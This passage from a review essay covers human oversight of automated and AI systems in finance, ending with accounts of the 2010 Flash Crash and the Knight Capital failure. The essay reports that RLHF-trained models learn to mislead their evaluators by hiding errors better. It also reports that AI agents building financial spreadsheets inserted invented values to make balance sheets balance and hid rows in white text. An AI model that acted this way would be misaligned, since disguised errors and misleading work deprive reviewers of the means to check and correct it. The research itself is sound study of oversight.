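Participants could fully understand their own robot's rule and switch the robot off at any time, which supervisors of real systems often cannot do. The flash crashes still happened. Bao and colleagues associate such events with inexperienced participants whose strategies happen to line up. Participants who understood their own robots still did not know what the other robots were about to do. The sudden price moves came early, so practice may have helped, and a team with a shared view of all the robots might have done better than individuals who could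 each see only their own.

In *Exploring Automated Trading*, Li studied how people watch a program for faults. In the first of two experiments, 24 people either traded with some help from automation or monitored an unfamiliar trading algorithm. Some used conventional screens, while others used screens that Li had designed, based on an analysis of the work, to help people in unanticipated situations. Li's screens did not help people detect faults better, and they led people to take greater risks when trading.

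Li then corrected design flaws in the automation and tested 24 new people with the same screens. This time those with the specially designed screens found faults significantly better. A bank that wants better oversight may therefore have to change the trading program itself, because a better display can be useless if the program's behavior is hard to supervise. Bainbridge similarly suggested that computers should use methods that operators can follow.

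### Telling good advice from bad

Many experts in finance approve or reject single recommendations instead of watching a stream of trades. For yes-or-no decisions, a little arithmetic shows when such a check improves on the machine. Let *a* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are right. The reviewer rejects a share *h* of the wrong ones, which is what she is there to do, and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. The pair's accuracy is then:

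a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The reviewer and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *h* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of right ones she rejects. If the machine is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose she catches 60% of the errors. If she also rejects 5% of the right recommendations, the pair is right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the machine. If she rejects 10% of them, the pair's accuracy drops to 87%. When the machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who still catches 60% of the errors must reject fewer than about 0.6% of the right recommendations to improve on it.

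In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people can make this distinction. They recruited participants on an online labour platform and asked them to make predictions about criminal defendants or loan applicants. In the loan task, participants estimated how likely an applicant was to default, with or without a statistical model's prediction. The researchers also varied how they presented the prediction, for example by requiring some participants to make their own estimate first and giving others an explanation.

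People generally made better predictions when they had the model's predictions to work from. But in every presentation format, participants failed to judge the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it was performing well. If reliance does not depend on quality, *h* and *f* are equal. The reviewer then makes a good model worse every time she overrides it, so she would do best never to intervene.

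Online workers are poor stand-ins for loan officers. They have no lending experience, cannot call an applicant or ask a colleague, and are not responsible for losses. Training might improve their judgment, although even professionals find it hard to learn from experience because feedback on loans is slow. The experiment is therefore better evidence that untrained people struggle to judge a model than that experts cannot do it.

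Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied whether people would use a model at all. Participants chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They had seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

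In the arithmetic above, algorithm aversion and automation bias are versions of the same failure, because in both cases the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A reviewer with automation bias might reject 2% of each, and one with algorithm aversion might reject 40% of each. A firm that urges its staff to trust the model more, or less, will move them from one failure towards the other. To help them tell the difference, it has to give them information that the model lacks or a way to test what the model proposes.

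*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of many experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Pairs usually gained when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and lost when the AI was better. We would expect this from the arithmetic, because the better the machine is, the more selective its reviewer has to be.

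That weakens the case for human review of credit models, since firms usually adopt a model because it outperforms their staff. But accuracy can be the wrong measure. Suppose a model approves 100 loans, of which 90 earn the bank 1,000 euros each and 10 lose it 5,000 each, for a profit of 40,000. An officer blocks six of the bad loans and nine of the good ones. Only 87 decisions are now correct instead of 90, but the bank saves 30,000 euros, gives up 9,000 and ends with a profit of 61,000. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would show the officer making the results worse. The same applies even more to a supervisor who raises many false alarms but recognises and stops one ruinous trade.

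### Explanations that persuade

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it widens the gap between how often she accepts good recommendations and how often she accepts bad ones. If it makes every recommendation look more convincing, she will accept more of both. Green and Chen's participants could not judge the model's accuracy even with an explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations across the experiments they pooled.

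Language models pose an added danger because developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the people who check the answers. Evaluators had limited time to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators approved more of its answers, but the answers were not correct more often, and evaluators were worse at spotting the wrong ones.

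This can happen without any intention to deceive. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 100 investment proposals, of which 80 are sound. A reviewer approves 95% of the sound proposals, 10% of those with crude mistakes and 40% of those with well-hidden ones. If all 20 bad proposals contain crude mistakes, she approves 76 sound proposals and 2 bad ones. If training that rewards her approval then replaces the crude mistakes with well-hidden ones, she still approves the 76 sound proposals, but also 8 bad ones. Her approval rate rises from 78% to 84%, which looks like progress, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

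Wen and colleagues did not study finance, and their evaluators had far less time than a bank's staff would have for an important decision. A bank can also have several people check a proposal and give them tools to recalculate its figures. These precautions would probably catch more mistakes, but training a model on the checkers' approval would still reward any mistakes they missed.

Developers can avoid some of this by training on results instead of expert approval. That suits fast trading programs, but the results of a long-term investment or a business loan arrive so late that developers are more tempted to train on approval. Experts also have enough time in these slower decisions to read an explanation and be misled by it.

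## Field data: professionals who compete with models or overrule them

Most participants in the laboratory studies were students or online workers, whereas field studies observe people who lend and invest for a living. Researchers in the field cannot set the true value of a share or a loan, as they can in the laboratory, so they need another fair comparison, such as random assignment or a simple rule that the expert could have followed instead.

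### Lenders who could adjust a credit model

For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for trade creditors, which are suppliers that lend to customers by letting them pay after delivery. The average supplier in the study had more than 7,000 customers. Each supplier sent Credit2B monthly records of who had paid and who was late. A neural network used these records, financial statements and other data to score each customer from 0 to 100, and Credit2B turned the score into a recommended credit line.

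Before the experiment, suppliers' screens showed the model's recommended credit line as a fixed number. Most suppliers used it in the paperwork for approving credit, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. At the end of November 2018, about half of the 428 suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that started at the model's recommendation. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Since suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

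Suppliers with the slider used it, and the average gap between the amount lent and the model's recommendation grew by 18% more in their group than in the other. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

On average, these choices turned out well. Costello and colleagues counted a default when a customer was on time one month and up to 30 days late the next. Defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The chance that a debt went to a collection agency also fell more. Customers' average score from Experian, a credit bureau that did not use Credit2B's lending data, improved by two to three points more on a scale of 100.

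The gain came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For listed companies, and for private companies on social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. The likely reason is that suppliers had information about the most obscure customers that was unavailable to the model. Some suppliers kept notes on their customers, one of which recorded a promise to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". The further a supplier departed from the model, the more likely it was to have written a note about that customer.

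Discretion did harm where many suppliers served the same customer. Payments from these customers got worse, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points relative to the other group's. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly took more risk to win sales, a trade-off that a model trained only to predict late payment cannot make. In support, they report that orders grew by 68% more among suppliers with the slider. But they could not match the orders to particular customers, and the figures came partly from buyers' own projections. Total lending also did not change, which is hard to reconcile with such a large rise in orders.

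The payment results cover only two months, and a late invoice is much less serious than a bankruptcy. Credit2B did not record where suppliers set the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They also did not preregister their subgroups, and Costello sat on the company's advisory board. Random assignment protects the overall comparison from most of these problems, but it cannot show how the suppliers' choices would have worked out in a recession.

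### Underwriters against an equation

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013, the lender introduced an automated system but kept its human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and at what rate. It randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to an underwriter or to the system alone. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky and paid an average interest rate of about 19%.

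The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 points (6.8%) lower, and their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

Jansen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that underwriters had an incentive to make bad loans. Lenders bid against one another for each application, and this lender required a special exception and a higher rate if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. For a $20,000 car, the limit was $25,000, so an underwriter who wanted to win the bid could offer a risky borrower $24,900 at a competitive rate. Underwriters did favour risky borrowers just below the limit. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate about 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans, and the machine's advantage in profit grew to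 7.5 points. The underwriters may have understood the risk of these loans and made them anyway.

The second explanation is that people struggled with complex cases. The researchers measured a loan's complexity by how far a statistical forecast of default was likely to miss. According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results declined sharply while the machine's stayed fairly stable. In the 2021 figures, the machine's profit advantage was 4.1 points in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. These results go against the common argument that firms should automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

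The machine was simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it in their online appendix as an equation whose weights came from a regression. The underwriters worked from guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers and set one interest rate for each tier. Two borrowers in the same tier with default risks of 15% and 25% would get the same rate under the guidelines, whereas an equation could produce different rates. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing, which the lender could have let its underwriters use too. The experiment compared the machine with underwriters following these guidelines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement.

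The lender randomised applications, but the profit figures cover only the roughly 7% that became loans. An underwriter, human or automated, who lends less can earn a higher percentage profit and still make less money in total. About two-fifths of the loans were also still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of the profit. This is less of a concern because the machine's advantage was similar, at 2.5 points, in the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

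### Why discretion helped suppliers and hurt the car lender

The two experiments seem to disagree about people's value in difficult cases. They differ in several ways that could explain it.

| | Suppliers with the slider | Car-loan underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Adjusted a model's recommendation | Decided without the automated system |
| What they knew beyond the data | Orders, visits and past dealings with the customer | Probably little, since applications came through dealers |
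| Temptation to take bad risks | Winning sales from rival suppliers | Winning the bid for the loan |
| What researchers measured | Late payment over two months | Default and profit over several years |
| Main result | Defaults fell by 13% more with discretion | The machine's loans earned 10.2% more |

The most important difference between suppliers and underwriters is probably private knowledge. A borrower with a thin credit file is hard for any model to assess, and an underwriter who has only that file is no better off, but a supplier who has dealt with the customer for years knows things that aren't in it. Suppliers also renew credit from month to month and soon learn who has paid, whereas a car loan may take years to default. Their experience is therefore closer to the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

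Once we allow for this, the results are quite consistent. Extra discretion added nothing for listed companies, about which suppliers had little private knowledge. It did harm when suppliers competed for customers and when underwriters competed for loans just below the 125% limit.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found both effects inside one Chinese company. Its loan officers see an AI model's recommendation before deciding on loans to small businesses. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which does not appear in standard data, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. A conference *Discussion* of the study lists what the officers wrote down, including a borrower's business prospects, family support and explanations for a lawsuit. The company did not assign soft information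 at random, so officers may have gathered more of it on loans that were already promising. The finding is more credible because it agrees with the slider experiment.

Most of an accurate model's recommendations are good, so a reviewer who rejects some at random will mostly reject good ones. Private information also explains how these reviewers can avoid that problem. An officer who knows that a borrower has just lost his main customer can reject the recommendation for that borrower and leave the others in place. The pooled laboratory experiments, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, are therefore a poor guide to how officers with knowledge of their own will perform.

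Firms may also be able to improve how officers use their knowledge. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, a professor at Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations, according to the university's own account in ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). If the result holds up, it favours asking officers for specific reasons to disagree over telling them to trust the model more or less.

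### Fund managers against a random choice

Investment managers have far more freedom than loan officers. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) tests how well managers use that freedom, using the daily holdings and trades of 783 share portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and most belonged to institutions such as pension funds. The data include 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales.

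For every sale, the researchers worked out what would have happened if the manager had sold another of her holdings, picked at random, on the same day:

value of a sale = average return of the shares she held − return of the share she sold

Suppose a professional investor sells $1 million of a share that returns 8% over the next year, while her holdings return 7.2% on average. Compared with selling a random holding, the sale has cost her 0.8 percentage points, or $8,000. For every purchase, the researchers compared her return with what she would have earned by putting the money into a random share she already owned.

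After a year, the managers' purchases had beaten the random alternative by almost 1.2 percentage points, but their sales had done about 0.8 points worse than random. Even though their portfolios beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year, a simple program that chose sales at random would have improved their selling.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers paid too little attention to sales. Managers put their effort into finding new shares and sold old ones to pay for them. One told an interviewer that selling was "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". Trading screens display recent returns prominently, and managers were over 50% more likely to sell the shares with the best or worst recent returns than those in the middle. Their purchases showed no similar pattern.

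Earnings announcements offered a test of this explanation. On those days, managers had a reason to look closely at a share whether or not they had been thinking of selling it. Their sales on announcement days did about 1.5 points better over the following year than those on other days, and beat the random rule. Their purchases on announcement days did about as well as usual. The largest fifth of sales, which managers presumably thought about more carefully, also did not lag behind the random rule over longer periods.

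The announcement result is less certain than the main finding. After a year, the difference has a standard error of 0.8 points and is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After nine months, it is clearer, at 2.7 standard errors from zero. Announcements also bring new information, which may give a manager a particular reason to sell that day. If information were the whole explanation, purchases should have improved too.

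Poor feedback may have kept the problem going. Managers and their clients see the prices of the shares in a portfolio every day, but shares that have been sold drop out of the reports. One manager said he deleted companies from his research list after selling their shares, so he would not have noticed if they recovered. The data do not measure how often managers looked back at what they had sold, so this explanation rests mostly on interviews. A firm could test it by sending a random group of managers regular reports on the shares they have sold. Inalytics, which employs Di Mascio and supplied the data, sells portfolio monitoring and would gain if firms decided they needed such reports.

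The study suggests that firms that ask managers to check a trading program shouldn't assume that skill at one kind of decision extends to others. A manager with an excellent overall record might improve the program's purchases but make its sales worse, and neither she nor her employer would learn this from the portfolio's total return.

### Analysts and managers against learned models

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that forecast share prices from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of most professional stock analysts. The human analysts did relatively well when a company was in financial distress or owned many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The AI did better when there was a lot of clear information to process. Analysts also narrowed the gap if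 their employers invested in AI.

Combining the analysts' forecasts with those of the model improved accuracy and avoided many of the most extreme errors. However, according to the *Discussion* of the Chinese lending study, the model made the final forecast, using the human forecast as one of its inputs. The result gives a firm good reason to keep its analysts and use what they know, but it does not establish that an analyst who reads the model's forecast can tell when to overrule it.

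deHaan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, compared an AI analyst with the managers of American mutual funds. The AI analyst adjusted the funds' past portfolios using only public information. Over about three decades, it would have beaten the great majority of the managers.

A back-test like this one, which applies a strategy to past data, can benefit from hindsight even if the model learns only from data that existed at the time, because today's researchers know which machine-learning methods work well on financial data. A manager in the early 1990s did not have those methods, the computing power to run them or convenient databases. If many funds had used the same model, their trades would also have moved prices and reduced the gains. The comparison is therefore better evidence that public information held unused value than that the managers were bad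 at their jobs.

Back-tests of language models carry a more direct risk. Text from 2024 describes the pandemic and what it did to share prices. If a researcher asks a model trained on that text to choose investments as though it were 2019, that information may influence its choices without anyone being able to tell.

### Seven weeks of simulated trading

A test that runs forward in time avoids this problem. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave several language models $10,000 each in simulated money and let them trade American shares and funds every hour from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. They compared the models with two well-known investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood.

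| Investor | Return over seven weeks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +14.2% |
| Bill Miller, represented by a fund | about +10% |
| Cathie Wood, represented by a fund | about +8% |
| S&P 500 index fund | about +4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.7% |
| GPT-5 | −1.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human experts have an advantage because they think independently of the market's consensus, but their results hardly support this, since a language model came first. The researchers used the returns of one fund associated with Miller and one associated with Wood, neither of whom took part in the contest. The funds' managers had no reason to aim for a good result over these seven weeks. Miller is famous for beating the S&P 500 fifteen years in a row, so choosing him as the typical expert brings hindsight back into the comparison.

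Two investors would be too few even in a longer contest, and seven weeks is very short. By the Sharpe ratio formula, a strategy would need an annual ratio of about 5.4 to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in that time, which is higher than the median of 4.3 for high-frequency firms in the study by Baron and colleagues. The ranking could easily have been different over the next seven weeks.

The same study rated how well models reproduced the reasoning of real investors, and leading models scored only 1.8 out of 5. But another language model did the rating, and many of the investors were online commentators with large followings. A low score means that a model reasoned differently from them, which is not necessarily a fault.

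### A stock exchange without its floor traders

Better evidence that people add something to automated markets comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor and continued electronically. Until then, brokers and market makers had worked on the floor alongside the algorithms that handled most trading. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch, 2025) examines what happened to the market without these floor traders.

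Markets were in turmoil for other reasons, so comparing prices before and after the closure would not have isolated its effect. The study instead compared the change for shares that lost their floor traders with the change for similar shares that had none. For example, if the cost of trading rose from 4 to 10 cents for the first group and from 4 to 9 cents for the second, this method would attribute only one cent of the increase to the closure.

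Brogaard and colleagues found that the closure raised trading costs, made prices more volatile, and moved them further from the researchers' estimates of value. This gives some support to Brunnermeier's proposal to preserve human trading, because it suggests that electronic trading did not fully replace what people had been doing.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the pandemic would otherwise have affected both groups of shares equally. The exchange also gives floor brokers privileges in its closing auction, so shutting the floor changed the trading rules as well as removing the people. The floor traders handled orders themselves rather than supervising algorithms, so they could have been valuable to the market without understanding any program that traded alongside them.

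### Spreadsheets that someone else has to check

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with finance professionals at building the spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies, plan takeovers and assess loans. Each task involved finding a company's accounts, choosing assumptions about its future and linking the results through many formulas. Experts graded the work on ten tasks against detailed marking schemes.

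| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | about 58 minutes | about 43 minutes |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to correct | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on two. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the researchers gave the agents only basic tools. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap in scores may already have changed.

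The faults that graders found are more informative than the averages because many of them made the work hard to check. The agents often typed in a number where a formula belonged. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and the analyst expects 5% growth. A formula produces 105, lets a reviewer see where the figure came from, and updates to 103 if she lowers the growth rate to 3%. A typed 105 looks the same on the screen but doesn't update when she changes the growth rate.

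One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with missing labels and white text, to imitate a function the spreadsheet software already provides. Agents also inserted invented values to make balance sheets balance. Reviewers normally check whether the two sides are equal as a quick test for errors, so an invented value hides the error. The professionals' work had weaknesses too, such as assuming constant growth without good reason. But their formulas were properly linked, so a reviewer could find a questionable assumption, change it and see the effect.

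Grading took an expert more than 2.5 hours per task, which lets us estimate how much time an agent would save. If a reviewer spends 2.5 hours on each GPT-5.4 spreadsheet and an expert has to rebuild two in ten at 18.3 hours each, the average is about 6.2 hours of expert time per spreadsheet. For Opus 4.6, with six rebuilds in ten, it is about 13.5 hours. Both are below 18.3 hours, but they leave out the time spent correcting usable drafts and the consequences of errors the reviewer misses. A hurried reviewer with no marking scheme would presumably miss more.

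Krumdick and colleagues also had a language model grade the agents' work, and it consistently gave higher marks than the experts did. The correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.62 when it used their marking scheme and 0.20 when it didn't. An AI grader may therefore save experts time, but in this case it depended on experts having already written down what to look for.

### Skill after a period of working with AI

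Bainbridge warned that operators would lose the skills they needed to check a machine and take over from it. The best-known recent measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The paper compared examinations from before and after the introduction, using only those that experienced doctors performed without the system. In the later examinations, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of patients.

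The study was observational, and the researchers had no matching group of doctors who never used the system. Something else may have changed at the clinics, such as the workload or the patients. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients falls from half to a quarter, the overall rate drops from 22.5% to about 18.8%, even though the doctors are as good as before. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for differences the clinics didn't record.

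A lower detection rate could also reflect lost attention rather than lost skill. Doctors used to a system that highlights growths may look less carefully without it, and might recover within days if someone pointed this out. Similarly, the fund managers sold badly on ordinary days but apparently sold well when an earnings announcement made them look at a share, so they seem to have already had the skill.

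Finance appears to have no equivalent measurement. None of the experiments with lenders took a model away after a period of use to see how well people decided without it. Meng and Chen assume in their model that investment managers lose skill this way, but they do not test the assumption with their portfolio data.

The slides for Chen and colleagues' *The value of Man in AI and Man* describe a Chinese lender where loan officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model made them all from 2021 to the middle of 2023. Officers then resumed making the decisions, with the model's recommendations in front of them. Some may have gone two and a half years without deciding on a loan. But because they could see the recommendations, their results do not show how good their judgement was without the model.

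A lender could measure this directly by hiding the recommendation on a small random sample of applications. It could then track the accuracy of officers' unaided decisions over several years and compare them with decisions by colleagues who had continued to work without the model. If accuracy fell, how quickly it recovered would help distinguish lost skill from lost attention, as Meng and Chen suggest. The lender would not know the results until the loans had been repaid or had defaulted.

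## Case reports: what the people in charge saw and did

The lenders and fund managers in the field studies were making routine decisions. The best evidence of what experts do when an automated system goes wrong comes from official investigations, in which regulators reconstruct events from trading records, internal messages and interviews. The four cases below are a market crash, a faulty software update, a mistyped order and a set of secretly altered models. In each, the people in charge may have failed to act in time, to understand what was happening or to verify it.

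### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gave their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on it.

The staffs traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could instead have sold the contracts as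 a single block, given the order to a broker or managed the sale personally. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

The rule's weakness was that it could make the program sell faster even when no new buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Suppose that traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency firms then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 60,000, the program sells 5,400. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the staffs' description of this "hot-potato" trading, and Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints their conclusion that high volume does not reliably show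 that a market can absorb more orders.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In total, longer-term investors who were selling had sold a net 80,000, while those who were buying had bought only 50,000. High-frequency firms and other short-term traders would not hold the difference. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the combined holdings of these firms never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

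The price of the E-mini dropped by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41. By the end, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange group CME, said that in the last moments several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts and the price fell by 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second.

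At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading. This safeguard acts when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level, could push the price too far. For five seconds traders could send, change and cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, and the price steadied and began to rise.

During the five-second pause, a person had time to send an order but not to find out why the price had fallen. The pause also applied only to the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The staffs reported that some firms switched to trading by hand and could not keep up, so they had to limit themselves to some of the shares they normally covered. Bainbridge and Brunnermeier predicted this difficulty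 for people who take over from machines. By 3:08 the E-mini had recovered almost all its losses.

Someone at the mutual fund company had time to stop the sell program, which had been running for 13 minutes by the final half-second, when nobody could have reacted. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. Its rule was simpler than anything the AFM's firms described, and the trader could have understood it completely without foreseeing how it would interact with everyone else's programs. The crash lasted 36 minutes from the first sale to the recovery, and the regulators' staffs took almost five months to explain it fully. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their full explanation to 30 September.

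### The dispute over what caused it

After the pause, the program sold about 40,000 contracts in six minutes, more than it had sold before the pause, while the price was rising. The size of its sales alone therefore cannot explain the crash. The staffs pointed to a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, and to the way other firms' programs responded.

Kirilenko and colleagues looked more closely at those other firms, using a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the accounts on both sides. They compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. For the high-frequency firms, the relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before, but for slower market makers it changed. On the days before the crash, the high-frequency firms also tended to buy just before the price rose, often taking the last contracts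 on offer at the old price. In a 2014 draft, the researchers had written that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

This finding suggests that a risk manager supervising such a program could not have relied on her usual statistics to warn her. If she had compared her firm's trading during the crash with its trading earlier in the week, she might have found nothing unusual, because the program was trading as it always did, in a market that could no longer absorb its trades.

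The paper does not independently confirm the staffs' account, because the staffs drew partly on its first draft and all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Others disagreed on basic facts. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never sent orders that would execute at once, but a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind. CME Group, which had an obvious interest in defending its markets, wrote to the regulators that they had functioned properly that day.

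In 2015 the US authorities introduced another explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with spoofing the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. His false sell orders had made the supply of contracts look greater than it was. He later pleaded guilty, which establishes that he deceived other traders but not that he caused the crash, since he had used the same method on many days when no crash followed. His false orders may still have helped to drive buyers away from a market that was already fragile.

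The staffs did not include spoofing in their 2010 explanation, even though they had confidential trading records and several months to study them. The AFM's concern that manipulation of a complex model could go unnoticed applies to investigators too. The trader at the mutual fund company, who could see only anonymous orders, had no realistic chance of identifying a spoofer that afternoon.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

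Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty order router. The router divided each customer order into smaller ones for the exchanges. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to introduce a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code for it. The code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

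In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the setting for the new scheme still switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders when it should have.

The first warnings were emails that an internal system began sending at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. They named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had an hour and a half to act, but anyone who read the emails would still have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the firm had last used it nine years earlier.

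When the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by over 10%. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

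When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. But their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also sent no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged and became inaccurate when volumes were high. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

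The technology team searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The decision was understandable, because the trouble had started on the new code's first day and undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault.

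No person could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but 45 minutes was ample time to disconnect the router. The staff could easily recognise the harm because the unwanted positions were on the screen. They left the router connected while they looked for an explanation, although they did not need one to disconnect it. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million.

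Disconnecting Knight's router would also have stopped customers' genuine orders, and the router accounted for about 1% of all US share trading. A manager who shut it down over a false alarm would have had to answer to those customers. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Another part of Knight's business did have automatic shutdowns, which stopped some strategies from trading when they reached a set profit-and-loss limit.

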